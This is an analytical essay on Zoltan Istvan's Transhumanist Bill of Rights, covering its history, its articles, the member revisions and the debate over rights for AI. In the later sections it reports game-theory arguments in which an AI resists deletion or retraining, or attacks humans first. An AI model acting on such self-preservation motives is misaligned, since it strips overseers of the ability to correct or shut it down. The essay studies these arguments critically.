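# Zoltan Istvan's Transhumanist Bill of Rights and Rights for Sentient AI

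## What is the Transhumanist Bill of Rights, and how did it come about?

The Transhumanist Bill of Rights is a one-page declaration that the American writer Zoltan Istvan took to the US Capitol in Washington on 14 December 2015, while running for president. It has a preamble and six articles. The first article claims a right to an indefinite lifespan, meaning one with no fixed biological limit, for people, "sentient artificial intelligences" and cyborgs (living beings with technological parts in their bodies). Members of the US Transhumanist Party, which Istvan had founded the year before, later voted twice to expand the text. The Uehiro Oxford Institute, an ethics institute, therefore lists him as the original author of a document that is now crowdsourced.

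Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. A short box in Istvan's *Immortality Bus delivers Transhumanist Bill of Rights to US Capitol* lists brain implants, bionic eyes and exoskeleton suits as examples. *The long dark teatime of the soul*, a 2022 article in the magazine Prospect, adds more speculative ones, such as uploading minds to computers and preserving the dead at low temperature. The movement predates Istvan's involvement. Hughes's radio programme *World Transhumanism* (2000) interviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. The number of transhumanists by the time of Istvan's campaign is uncertain. Fusion's *His name is Zoltan, he wants to live forever* quotes the journalist Elmo Keep, who gave a range from 10,000 to 2 million, which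 suggests that nobody had counted them.

Transhumanism is a movement about human ageing, but the bill also includes rights for machines. Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, sees an old idea behind this. Fuller (2016) argues in *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism* that the bill gives political form to the thinking of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who held that a single set of equations for self-regulating systems could describe humans, animals and machines. On this view, there is no obvious reason to grant rights to a person with machine parts but not to a machine with a mind.

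### Istvan, his novel and his party

Istvan came to transhumanism through journalism. He took a degree in philosophy and religion at Columbia University, reported for the National Geographic Channel and, according to Scientific American's *Turned off by Trump and Clinton?*, made money in real estate. He dates his conversion to an assignment in Vietnam, where he nearly stepped on a land mine while reporting on mines in the former demilitarised zone. The writer Mark O'Connell, who travelled with the campaign, tells the story in a magazine article excerpted in Fight Aging!'s *The Transhumanist Advocacy of Zoltan Istvan*. O'Connell treats the story with some caution, describing it as part of "the narrative he had constructed about his life".

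In 2013 Istvan published *The Transhumanist Wager*, a thriller. Its hero, according to Closer to Truth's profile *Zoltan Istvan*, is Jethro Knights, a philosopher who seeks immortality through science. The wager goes roughly as follows. Someone who values life will want as much of it as possible. Nobody can know whether anything comes after death, and doing nothing about death does not improve the odds, so the sensible bet is to work for the science that might defeat it.

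Fuller compares this with Pascal's wager in *Does This Pro-science Party Deserve Our Votes?* (2017), in Issues in Science and Technology. Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God, because a mistaken believer loses little while a mistaken unbeliever may face damnation. Istvan's version is for secular people who still want what religion promised. Instead of hell, they face certain death if they do nothing and there is no God. But the argument also assumes that the research has some real chance of succeeding within their lifetime. Istvan was confident that it did. When he announced his run in 2014, one of his goals was to get scientists the resources to overcome death within 15 to 20 years.

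Istvan founded the Transhumanist Party on 7 October 2014 with an article in the Huffington Post. According to the calendar on the party's first website, which he has kept online, the party chose its first officers on 3 December, and they voted that month to make him their presidential candidate. The party invited the public to join on 1 January 2015, when it already had a nominee. In an assessment that Scientific American quotes, Fuller called it a "one-man party" and wrote that he knew of no other transhumanist group that had endorsed the campaign. Some transhumanists petitioned against Istvan's candidacy in October 2015, in *Transhumanists Should Disavow Zoltan* (2015). This is relevant to the bill because its preamble says that "transhumanists establish" it. Istvan has written that he and other transhumanists considered the text carefully, but he names no co-author.

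The futurist David Wood recalls on his blog, in *Zoltan Istvan*, that Istvan started his campaign with three goals and some months later added plans to declare a bill of rights in Washington and to travel in a giant coffin. By the end of the race, the bill was the first of the 20 points in the platform on the party's old website, which promises to "lay groundwork" for the rights of conscious robots and cyborgs. Later points include a universal basic income, the legalisation of all drugs, more money for space exploration and a "Transhumanist Olympics".

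*The long dark teatime of the soul* notes that Istvan was not on any state's ballot in 2016, and he told a skeptical science writer interviewing him for Scientific American that he had no chance of winning. Fuller's statement that the party "consistently polled fifth" therefore needs some care. Istvan himself claimed that the party was "likely trafficking 5th overall", which sounds like a ranking by web traffic. He ran to get attention. In SBS's *The US Presidential candidate who wants to cancel death*, he says his "real goal" is to get millions of people to consider longevity and "cyborgism". Fight Aging!, whose author is a transhumanist, compares this method with that of a young single-issue party in Europe, which stands for election because reporters cover elections.

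### The Immortality Bus

Istvan made a bus look like a coffin to attract reporters, and told SBS it was a publicity stunt. He raised a little over $27,000 on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo and bought a 1978 Blue Bird Wanderlodge, a 38-foot recreational vehicle. He and his helpers turned it into a brown casket in his front yard in Mill Valley, north of San Francisco, and put plastic flowers on the roof. They painted "Science vs. The Coffin" above the bumper, as IEEE Spectrum's *AI for President* (2016) noted. He made a milder pitch to voters, telling Love in *Vote or die?* that anyone who supported him was really just supporting "somebody who's out for your own health".

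The bus left San Francisco on 5 September 2015. It stopped first in Tehachapi, California, at a festival for people who experiment on their own bodies, where Istvan and a reporter from Vox each had a microchip implanted. The bus then went through Las Vegas and San Diego to Arizona, where the group visited Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. O'Connell caught up with the bus in Las Cruces, New Mexico. He found Istvan with a volunteer named Roen Horn, who explained why he was there by saying, "I just really don't want to die."

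The tour went from Texas across the South. In Alabama the riders walked uninvited into a megachurch to hand out pamphlets on transhumanism. They also stopped at the museum of the Freedom Riders, the activists who rode buses through the South in 1961 to challenge segregation, and Istvan argued there that cyborg rights would be another civil rights battle. He had made the same comparison to O'Connell, calling transhumanism "the next great civil rights debate". This comparison explains why a campaign about medical research ended with a bill of rights rather than just a budget. Istvan also had a spending figure in mind, a trillion dollars for life extension, which he compared with the roughly six trillion he expected the Iraq War to cost.

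After further stops in North Carolina and Florida the bus turned up the eastern seaboard to Washington.

### At the Capitol

O'Connell reports that Istvan planned well in advance to climb Capitol Hill and fix the bill to the bronze door of the Rotunda, as Martin Luther by tradition nailed his 95 theses to a church door in Wittenberg in 1517. Istvan finished editing the text on the steps of the Supreme Court, across the street from the Capitol. The next day he read it aloud on the Capitol steps to journalists and bus riders. He then posted it on an outside wall of the building instead of the Rotunda door, but it did not stay up long.

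Istvan gives the fullest description of the scene in *Transhumanist Bill of Rights*, on his website. Armed Capitol police stood by and threatened to arrest him, and some onlookers thought it was a joke. The weather was bad, and the paper "didn't stick well" and soon fell off. He left all of this out of the account he wrote at the time, *Immortality Bus Delivers Newly Created Transhumanist Bill of Rights*, a post on the Huffington Post's open platform for contributors. That post describes a successful delivery and adds that he hand-delivered a copy to the office of Barbara Boxer, then a senator for California, his home state. The original sheet and the bus are due to go on display in a museum in the Napa Valley.

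Istvan has given two dates for the event. In his 2015 post, the caption under the photograph of the posting dates it to 14 December 2015. The same date appears above the text of the bill on the party's old website. Fuller also used it a year later, but he took his copy from that website, so he doesn't independently confirm the date. Istvan's current website dates the final edits to 14 November and the reading to 15 November.

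The December date is more likely to be right. The 2015 post appeared about a week after 14 December. The page with the November dates mentions the bill's publication in Wired in 2018, so Istvan must have written that page at least two and a half years after the event. Also, 14 December 2015 was a Monday, when a Senate office would normally be open, while 15 November was a Sunday.

### What "delivered" meant in law

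Istvan's text is a "bill" in the sense of the US Bill of Rights, a list of claims against government, and not in the congressional sense of a draft law. Only a senator or representative can introduce a draft law in Congress. Both chambers then have to pass it, and the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. The ten amendments in the US Bill of Rights became law because Congress proposed them and the states ratified them. Leaving a page with a senator's staff, which any constituent may do, starts neither procedure and has the same legal weight as a letter.

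There is no sign that Boxer or any other member of Congress introduced the text, and it binds no government, court or company. This can be easy to miss because Istvan wrote it like a statute. He included a threat of legal penalties in one article and, in others, duties for "all nations and their governments", which no American law could impose. When writing about the bill, he was more modest, saying that he and his fellow transhumanists hoped the United States and other governments would incorporate it into law in some way, and that the text could change as technology did.

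Istvan's immediate purpose was more political than legal. In Cato Unbound's *Becoming Transhuman* (2018), he writes that the first goal was to get American politicians thinking about the future of rights. He was also responding to a debate among scientists in late 2015 over a moratorium on some kinds of gene editing. In his post about delivering the bill, he gives his opposition to such moratoriums as one reason it was necessary. That argument concerned living people and existing techniques, whereas the bill claimed rights for conscious machines before any existed.

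Istvan's larger hope is that public pressure will lead the United Nations to amend its Universal Declaration of Human Rights to cover machine intelligences, cyborgs and other advanced beings. He returned to the idea the following year in Quartz's *Do transhumanists need their own bill of rights*. Some countries once regarded free speech or a right to education as out of reach, he argues, but such rights are now common, partly because governments have often used the Declaration as a blueprint.

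This is historically fair. The Declaration is not a treaty and did not bind states when the General Assembly adopted it in 1948, but it gained influence later as drafters of constitutions and treaties borrowed from it. So a text without legal force can end up shaping law. But 48 states voted for the Declaration, whereas Istvan started his page as a candidate who was on no ballot. He also wanted the Declaration's wording changed, while the United Nations has extended human rights by adding treaties and leaving the 1948 wording alone.

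Istvan stepped down as party chairman after the 2016 election. He ran for governor of California as a Libertarian in 2018 and against Donald Trump in the 2020 Republican presidential primaries. He also earned a master's degree in practical ethics at Oxford, according to his website. In 2025 he entered the 2026 race for governor of California as a Democrat, but he withdrew before the primary.

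## What do the articles say, and how did the revisions change them?

Version 1.0, the page that Istvan took to the Capitol, has fewer than 300 words. Some of its articles are freedoms from interference, like free speech, which mostly requires other people to leave the speaker alone. Others are claims to a service, like schooling, which somebody has to pay for. A few only impose a duty and give nobody a right. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, commenting on a similar document in *Review of the cyborg bill of rights 1.0*, remarks that anybody can declare a right, but only some declared rights make sense or last. A useful check on a declared right is to ask who would have to do what to fulfill it.

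### Version 1.0, article by article

The preamble gives the reason for the document but grants no rights itself. The reason is that technology is changing human beings and may create "advanced sapient and sentient life". Sentient beings can feel or have experiences, and sapient beings can reason and reflect at roughly a human level or above, though Istvan defined neither word. The preamble's goals come almost word for word from older texts: "life, liberty, security of person" from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the pursuit of happiness from the American Declaration of Independence.

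Article 1 entitles "human beings, sentient artificial intelligences, cyborgs, and other advanced sapient life forms" to end involuntary suffering (a phrase that critics later disputed), make "personhood improvements" and achieve an indefinite lifespan. The article gives nobody a matching duty. It could be read as granting only a freedom, so that a government couldn't stop someone from taking an anti-ageing drug that worked, or as also requiring somebody to develop and supply the drug. Istvan wrote that Articles 1, 2 and 6 together convey the right to live indefinitely, and Article 6 does make governments responsible for supplying the drug.

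Article 2 protects citizens and is the only article with a penalty. It prohibits "cultural, ethnic, or religious perspectives" that influence government policy from impeding life extension science or public health, or reducing the number of hours that citizens live. It is unclear whether a court would punish the official who made the policy or the people who persuaded him.

In Article 3, the four groups from Article 1 "agree to uphold" morphological freedom, the right to do whatever they want with their bodies or intelligence "so long as it doesn't hurt anyone else". Each holder has a duty to uphold this freedom for all the others. It also covers the dead and the unconscious, so it would protect someone who had asked a company to freeze her body.

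Article 4 imposes only a duty. The same groups must take "every reasonable precaution" against existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Istvan's examples include asteroids, plagues, war and "rogue artificial intelligence", so sentient AIs would have to help guard against other AIs.

Article 5 obliges all nations and governments to "embrace and fund space travel", partly to provide a refuge if the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The beneficiaries are citizens and "transhumanity", a word that appears nowhere else in the text. The article specifies no amount or deadline, so it's hard to see what an individual could demand under it.

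Article 6 of Version 1.0 classifies involuntary ageing as a disease and obliges governments to offer their citizens technologies to overcome it. This obligation is the version's clearest entitlement to a service. The classification matters in practice because drug regulators generally approve treatments for recognised conditions.

Articles 1, 3 and 4 name AIs and cyborgs, whereas Articles 2, 5 and 6 are about citizens, nations and governments. A cyborg would usually be a citizen anyway, but a sentient AI would be one only if some country made it one. Without citizenship, it would have the right to an indefinite lifespan under Article 1, but Article 6 would not require any government to provide the means. It would still owe the full duty in Article 4.

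### Article 2, religion and voting

Istvan's summary of Article 2 is milder than the text. In his post about the delivery, he describes the article as a government's promise not to put cultural, ethnic or religious policies ahead of its citizens' health and longevity, which resembles the separation of church and state. Under this summary, a legislature could not ban a therapy merely because a church considered it sinful, and many people who aren't transhumanists would agree with that.

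But the article itself is about perspectives, which voters also hold. Suppose a Catholic voter opposes research on human embryos and writes to her senator, who then votes to cut its funding. Her religious view has influenced policy and impeded life extension science, so under the literal text somebody has broken the law. In the United States, the First Amendment protects her religion, her speech and her right to petition the government. Congress could not enact Article 2 in this form without a constitutional amendment. American courts also do not strike down a law just because it matches a religious teaching. In Harris v. McRae (1980), the Supreme Court upheld limits on federal funding for abortion and rejected the argument that coinciding with Catholic doctrine made them an establishment of religion.

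Making legality depend on motive is also awkward. Another senator who votes for the same cut to save money does nothing wrong under Article 2, although the laboratory loses the same grant. Legislators often have several reasons at once. And "cultural" is broad enough to cover almost any conviction about how to live, including the transhumanist conviction that a longer life is better. The clause about life hours makes this worse, because a town that licenses a bar because its residents like to drink together has arguably put culture ahead of life hours.

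Every bill of rights puts some things beyond the reach of majorities, as a defender could reply, and courts do sometimes look at the purpose behind a law. But when they find a bad purpose, they strike down the law and take no action against the people who argued for it. Istvan could have got most of what he wanted by barring governments from restricting life extension research without evidence of harm, a rule that would treat believers and everyone else alike.

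### Morphological freedom and who answers for it

Fuller regards the bill's explicit commitment to morphological freedom as its distinctive feature. He compares this commitment with the philosophy of Robert Nozick, a libertarian who held that people are free to do whatever they want if they leave others equally free. According to Fuller, transhumanists go further by also wanting people to be free to be whoever they want.

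He is concerned about how this affects responsibility. Before John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, families and corporate bodies such as churches held personhood, and individuals got it by belonging to them. A noble and a serf who committed similar murders could expect different treatment. Locke attached personhood to the individual, who makes decisions and has to answer for them. According to Fuller, this relied on the factual assumption that people have different strengths but are about equally capable and vulnerable overall, so they need each other. That assumption may fail if some people live for centuries or greatly expand their memories.

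Article 3 also has no rule for deciding when an enhanced person is still the same person as before. Fuller observes that transhumanists put more effort into extending human abilities than into explaining this. Courts would need an explanation to decide, for example, whether a man who borrows money and then rewrites his memories and temperament still owes the debt.

Fuller concludes that morphological freedom, despite its libertarian language, fits better with collective responsibility. Some people who experiment on themselves will end up disabled. A welfare state handles such risks by pooling them, since anyone healthy now may become sick later. He thinks this may explain why Istvan campaigned for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It would let people try another way of being and give it up if it didn't work out, somewhat as bankruptcy law lets borrowers start again.

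This argument is more convincing about who should pay than about who is to blame. Public health systems already treat motorcyclists who crash, and nobody blames taxpayers for the crash. A society can likewise share the cost of a botched implant and still hold people accountable for what they do with a working one.

Fuller also changes the limit in Article 3 when he restates it. Istvan's version lets people be as they wish as long as they don't hurt anyone, while Fuller's only requires that they don't interfere with anyone else's right to act similarly. A father who altered his brain so that he no longer cared about his children would hurt them without restricting their freedom to alter themselves, so Fuller's version would allow it and Istvan's wouldn't.

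Sarah Sloat objected in the online magazine Inverse that morphological freedom is a fantasy, because your body isn't just your own. The father is one example of how that could be true, and someone who weakens his own immune system and spreads an infection is another. Istvan's clause about hurting others covers the infection fairly easily. Other cases depend on what counts as hurt. Counting grief and expense would leave people free to make hardly any serious changes to their bodies, while counting only direct injury would give families and taxpayers no say and leave Sloat's objection standing.

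In the same 2015 post, Istvan called morphological freedom especially important in an age of gene editing and designer babies. But Article 3 covers only what people do with their own attributes. A parent who edits an embryo is changing somebody else's body, so the article gives the parent no right to do it. If the edit goes wrong, the clause about hurting others counts against the parent.

### How members rewrote the text

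Istvan had expected revisions, and wrote in 2015 that futurists generally don't think any constitution should be permanent. Gennady Stolyarov II took over when Istvan stepped down as chairman of the US Transhumanist Party. Members proposed articles for Versions 2.0 and 3.0, then ranked the competing wordings in electronic votes.

The party counts ranked ballots by instant runoff. Suppose 100 members rank three wordings, and 40 put A first, 35 put B first and 25 put C first. No wording has a majority, so C drops out and its 25 ballots go to those members' second choices. If 20 go to B and five to A, B wins 55 to 45, although A led at the start. A wording can't win this way if it would lose a head-to-head vote against each of the others. But the method doesn't ensure that the winning articles are consistent with one another.

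Wired reprinted Version 2.0 in August 2018, and the party published Version 3.0 that December. The party was small, with about 880 members in May 2018 and 1,000 on 7 July. Of those 1,000, 704 could vote in American elections. The other 296 were "allied members", who can also vote inside the party. Stolyarov (2024), in *U.S. Transhumanist Party and Nevada Transhumanist Party Positions*, quotes the party's rule that allied membership is open to "any being capable of logical reasoning and of the expression of political opinions", and says the party checks for "non-sentient bots" among its voters. Zoltan Istvan's website invites anyone to have a say "every few years", and membership is free in any country. But Stolyarov was still quoting Version 3.0 as the party's text almost six years after its publication.

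The number of articles grew from six to 43. Michael Cook, the editor of MercatorNet, described an intermediate version with at least 24 articles in *Do transhumanists need a bill of rights?*, published in November 2018, a month before Version 3.0 came out. That version keeps Istvan's sentence about involuntary ageing as Article VI and incorporates all the rights in the Universal Declaration, including freedom of religion, which Version 1.0 lacked. Cook expected that reconciling the two documents would give lawyers a lot of work.

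Some of the added length in later versions seems to come from writing out the Declaration's rights in full. Article XXV of Version 3.0, as Stolyarov quotes it, repeats the Declaration's ban on slavery but changes "no one" to "no sentient entity". Article I reuses the Declaration's list of forbidden grounds for discrimination and adds planetary origin, manner of birth and "biological or non-biological origins". It also grants the rights to sentient entities only "to the extent of their individual decisions". This most naturally means that people may decline a right, so nobody would have to live indefinitely.

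### Who counts as a sentient entity

The later versions call everyone who has rights under the bill "sentient entities". In the text MercatorNet describes, these are human beings (including genetically modified ones), cyborgs, digital intelligences, animals with enhanced intellect, plants or animals enhanced to be capable of intelligent thought, and other advanced sapient life forms. The current list is essentially the same.

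The word "sentient" is misleading here, because the list in practice depends on sapience. A dog is sentient in the ordinary sense because it can feel pain, but it isn't on the list unless someone enhances its mind. Istvan seems to have intended something like this from the start, since he writes in Cato Unbound that he insists on the words "advanced sapient". Version 3.0 uses both terms. Article I is about sentient entities, while Article X adds to morphological freedom a duty to treat "all sapients as individuals".

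Version 3.0 also has a test for rights, which ranks sentience in seven levels and requires an entity to reach level 5. The main criterion at that level is being "lucid", or aware of one's own awareness. This is a demanding standard for sentience, since a creature could suffer badly without ever reflecting on it. Cook had already complained that babies and people with severe brain damage appeared to have no place among the sentient entities. His complaint seems mistaken about the list he was reading, which starts with human beings and sets no conditions. It has more force against the test in Version 3.0, because a newborn who has rights under the list is probably not lucid and so may not qualify.

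The test would be difficult to apply to a machine. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) notes that the science of sentience and consciousness is unsettled and has no universally accepted indicators. An examiner could check whether a system monitors its own processing and reports on it accurately, but that wouldn't show that the system experiences anything, and "aware" normally implies that it does.

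One response is to stop looking for experience. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI without any feelings could in principle still be a person. It uses the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that persons have two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of what is good in life. A being with both would have strong moral status even if it was not sentient. The lucidity test is closer to this view than its vocabulary suggests, because it also picks out minds that can reflect. But Version 1.0 might not cover an AI without feelings, because Istvan gave rights in it only to "sentient artificial intelligences".

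Even if everyone agreed on which entities the bill should cover, those entities would have little in common. In *An Evaluation of Transhumanist Bill of Rights From Current and Future Perspective* (2019), Erdem Öngün asks how far one set of rights can meet all their needs. Cook jokingly makes the same point about Article XV, which guarantees private internet access to all sentient entities, by wondering whether that includes dolphins.

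### Health care, income, copies and privacy

Version 1.0 obliges governments to offer treatments for ageing, but only to citizens. The later Article VII grants universal health care to all sentient entities. Version 3.0 allows governments, private providers or a mixture of both to provide this care, as long as it is in practice "abundant, inexpensive, accessible, and effective". Patients are therefore entitled to care of that standard, but no particular institution is responsible for providing it.

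The party encountered this gap in 2024, when Nevada voted on revising the part of its constitution about public support for people with disabilities. Stolyarov found that the bill takes no position on whether government should provide such support, so the party stayed neutral. The same ballot included a proposal to stop allowing slavery as a criminal punishment. Article XXV bans slavery without exceptions, so the party supported the proposal.

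Basic income was in Istvan's campaign platform but not in his bill. Members added it as Article XIX. They also added Article XII, which extends reproductive freedom to new methods, as MercatorNet reports. Under it, a sentient entity could make a "mind clone" (a copy of its own mind), have a child with only one parent, or create a benevolent artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

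These two additions fit together badly, because a woman who made a thousand copies of her mind would create a thousand sentient entities, each with its own right to life, health care and an income. Her private decision would multiply the public cost of supporting her by about a thousand. Stolyarov (2019) argues more generally, in *The United States Transhumanist Party and the Politics of Abundance*, that most of society's problems stem from scarcity and that emerging technologies can dramatically reduce it. Perhaps they can, but copies of a mind would still need computers and electricity, and if copying is easy, the number of copies could grow as fast as the supply of both. The bill as Cook describes it doesn't limit how many copies people can make of themselves.

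Copies would be a problem for voting as well. Fuller imagined a thousand simulated people on one computer who gradually pick up each other's memories, until it is hard to say how many individuals there are. He was tempted to weight their votes the way the British music charts weighted streams, with 100 counting as one download. People who existed only as simulations would then have to band together to be heard alongside people with bodies.

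Version 1.0 has nothing on privacy, which is prominent in the text that MercatorNet describes. That text forbids cloning another person without permission and limits the state's power to watch its citizens. Yet Article XXI allows all sentient entities to join their minds to a "collective noosphere", a shared sphere of thought, to preserve their self-consciousness forever. The permission rule would presumably cover people who join, but it is less clear what protects the friends and relatives whose secrets they remember.

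## Why does Istvan want rights for AI, and do his arguments hold?

The bill names sentient AIs among its rights holders but doesn't explain why they should have rights. In later articles, from 2018 and 2019, Istvan argued that denying rights to minds as capable as ours would repeat old injustices. In an article from about February 2023, he added an appeal to self-interest, arguing that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) might treat us better if we had already been good to AI.

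### The comparison with civil rights

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. The following April, Cato Unbound, the online magazine of a libertarian think tank, published five writers' views on what this meant for the legal status of machines. Istvan called the award a publicity stunt but applauded it for making people think about robot rights. He wrote in the magazine that if the United Nations didn't soon extend its Universal Declaration of Human Rights to machine intelligences, it would show that "we have learned little" from the struggles over women's suffrage, racism and LGBT rights.

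In *Do cyborgs need their own legal rights?*, Istvan (2019) asks whether machines as intelligent as us will deserve protection. He predicts "another wave of civil strife" if society refuses to accept that new kinds of intelligent life need rights. LGBTQ friends had told him that a futurist bill of rights would distract from their own unfinished campaign. He wrote that he respected their concern, but that it would not slow the technology down.

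The comparison with women and black Americans works best for a machine that can suffer. Both groups had the same capacities as the people who excluded them, and said so. But in his 2019 essay, Istvan asks about intelligence, while his bill requires sentience, and a machine might have one without the other. If a program beats everyone at chess but feels nothing, switching it off does not obviously wrong it.

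Wesley J. Smith, a lawyer who chairs the Discovery Institute's Center on Human Exceptionalism, rejects the comparison altogether. In *Robots Should Not Have "Rights"*, he writes that the people whom past societies excluded were "inherent equals" and that machines are not. Years earlier, Smith (2009) had described the robots that transhumanists imagine as computers with very sophisticated software, which a person could damage but not harm, much like a toaster. He was answering a newspaper column by the philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Agata Sagan. They replied that designing robots with humanlike capacities "might incidentally give rise to consciousness", as Smith quotes them in *Singer Versus Smith on "Robot Rights" and Human Exceptionalism*.

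The toaster comparison works only if no machine will ever feel anything, which is the point in dispute. "Inherent equals" has a similar problem, because defenders of slavery also thought the people they enslaved were inherently unequal. Smith can answer that being human settles the matter. His rule has an advantage over tests of mental capacity like the one in Version 3.0, since no human can fail it. In *AI Machines*, Smith warns that some intellectuals who want to treat machines as persons would also stop treating some humans as persons. That is a good reason to protect every human, but a law could do so and also protect a machine that suffers.

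The date of Smith's reply to Istvan is unclear. The Discovery Institute's copy has a web address from December 2025, and Smith calls Istvan a candidate for governor, which fits 2025 better than early 2023, though Istvan had also run for governor in 2018. But Smith introduces Istvan's article with the word "Now", as if it had just come out.

### The wager

Smith was answering Istvan's Newsweek article, *Why Giving Rights to Robots Might One Day Save Humans*. Istvan, then a graduate student at Oxford, presents robot rights as a bet, setting aside whether robots deserve them. By the end of the century, an AI might be thousands of times more powerful than humans and able to extend their lives indefinitely. If people treat AI well now, it may feel grateful to its "compassionate creators" and protect them.

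Istvan had already adapted Pascal's wager in his novel, where the prize was a longer life. In his argument for AI rights, a future AI takes God's place, and giving robots rights takes the place of believing. He takes the threat of punishment from Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on the forum LessWrong in 2010. Roko imagined a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. The punishment is meant to motivate people to help now, which is puzzling, because by the time the AI exists it can't change what they did. Istvan's AI acts from a simpler motive, either gratitude or resentment.

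But an AI may have neither feeling. Rachel Lomasky, a machine learning researcher, wrote in Cato Unbound's *Citizen Robot* exchange that it is "a bit naive" to assume robots will want what we want, or want anything at all. Gratitude is useful to people because they rely on exchanging favours, and intelligence alone doesn't produce it. Istvan could reply that companies train today's models on huge amounts of human writing, so a later system might pick up human attitudes to kindness and cruelty. That is possible, but the AI's character would then depend mainly on its training, and rights might contribute very little.

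Istvan considers three alternatives to his bet. The first is to stop developing AI. He thinks this is unlikely because countries want growth and power, the same motives that led them to build nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a mixed precedent, though, because nine countries have them but many others could have built them and chose not to. Politicians and researchers have since taken up the idea of stopping or slowing AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread development over perhaps a decade. These are only proposals, so Istvan may still be right.

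Istvan thinks doing nothing is also risky, because our damage to the environment might aggravate a superintelligence. The remaining option is to merge with AI by uploading our minds into it and steering it from inside, but he says this might fail and the AI might "feel violated". This is a large change from 2018, when he wrote in Cato Unbound that there was "really only one thing to do", which was to merge with the technology and "go full cyborg".

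### Testing the bet with invented numbers

Let p be the chance that such a superintelligence ever exists. Let g be the chance that giving AI rights makes it treat us better than it otherwise would, and h the chance that rights make it treat us worse. V is the value of what is at stake, and C is the cost of granting the rights. The bet pays if

p(g − h)V > C

Suppose that p = 0.1, g = 0.02, V = 1,000 and C = 1.5. If rights can't backfire, h = 0 and the expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2, which is more than the cost of 1.5. If h = 0.01, the expected benefit falls to 1, which is less than the cost. The break-even point is h = 0.005, so a bet with a 2% chance of helping is worthwhile only if the chance of backfiring is below 0.5%.

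Istvan's article is mostly about how large V is. Raising V improves the bet only if g is larger than h, and makes it worse if h is larger. Critics of Pascal raise a similar objection, that some other god might punish people who believe for the sake of a reward. The danger is more concrete here, because a right to go on existing could stop a company from shutting down an AI that turned out to be hostile. Also, g includes only the cases in which rights change the outcome, not those in which an AI would have been kind or hostile anyway.

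The wager looks better when the rights require little sacrifice. With C = 0.5, it is worth making even at h = 0.01. It is therefore a better argument for small courtesies to AI, which are easy to grant and still let people switch the AI off, than for the indefinite lifespan in Article 1.

### A legal argument from self-interest

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AI rights for the sake of human safety, but they don't rely on gratitude. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they imagine an AI that is at least as capable as people and whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's. The law treats software as property, so the owner may delete or retrain the AI. The AI therefore has a reason to strike first. Humans can foresee this, so they have a reason to strike first too.

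They model this as a game. The table lists the AI's payoff first and the humans' second. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Humans attack or exploit the AI | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI doesn't attack, and has no rights | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |
| AI doesn't attack, and has a right not to be deleted | 1,500 and 3,500 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

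Without rights, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. They would have got 3,000 each by leaving each other alone.

A right against deletion changes the result. Humans still exploit the AI, but it now gets 1,500 for obeying and only 1,000 for rebelling, so it obeys. Oddly, this peace lasts only as long as humans go on exploiting the AI, because if they left it alone, it would do better by attacking them.

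It is also fragile. If a successful attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is no longer enough to satisfy both sides, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. The AI also has little reason to trust the promise, since humans give something up by protecting the AI and could change the law later.

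Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, which companies already have. An AI might develop a cancer drug in return for computing power, for example. Both sides gain from each trade, and they would lose all future trades if they went to war. An AI doesn't need feelings for this to work, as long as it responds to incentives.

This argument is stronger than Istvan's because it specifies what the AI gains from peace. But it depends on humans continuing to have something worth trading. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would, even if AI became better at everything, because the AI's time would be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. Some trade may continue for that reason, but it may not be valuable enough to prevent a war, especially if the AI could take the land and energy that people use. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights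 they propose are not a complete solution.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is also a problem for Istvan's bill. Article 1 protects an AI's lifespan, and Article 3 protects its control over its own intelligence. These are close to the rights that Salib and Goldstein find unreliable and possibly harmful when granted alone. Version 1.0 doesn't mention contracts, property or lawsuits.

### Ten thousand copies and a vote

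David Friedman, an economist who taught law at Santa Clara University, thinks the word "robot" misleads people, because an AI is a program and its owner can copy it. In *Don't Let the Robots Distract You* (Cato Unbound, 2018), he imagines an AI citizen that rents ten thousand computers for two days just before an election. It loads a copy of itself onto each one and casts ten thousand votes. It then has all but one of the computers shut down, and Friedman asks whether that would be mass suicide or mass murder.

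Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, calls a similar problem the "Copy or Vote Paradox" in Cato Unbound's *Much Ado about Robots* (2018). American law recognises a right to have children and a right to vote. An AI that reproduced by copying itself could claim both rights and win any election. Calo concludes that the law could not accommodate artificial people without a complete overhaul.

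This is a strong objection to giving AIs every right that humans have, but a weaker one to giving them any rights at all. Children, for example, have a right not to be beaten even though they can't vote. Version 1.0 doesn't give AIs a vote either, although later versions bring the problem back by including mind clones. A country could also give each group of copies one vote, or make new copies wait 18 years to vote. But Lomasky points out that it's hard to say how old a being is if someone can switch it off or reset it.

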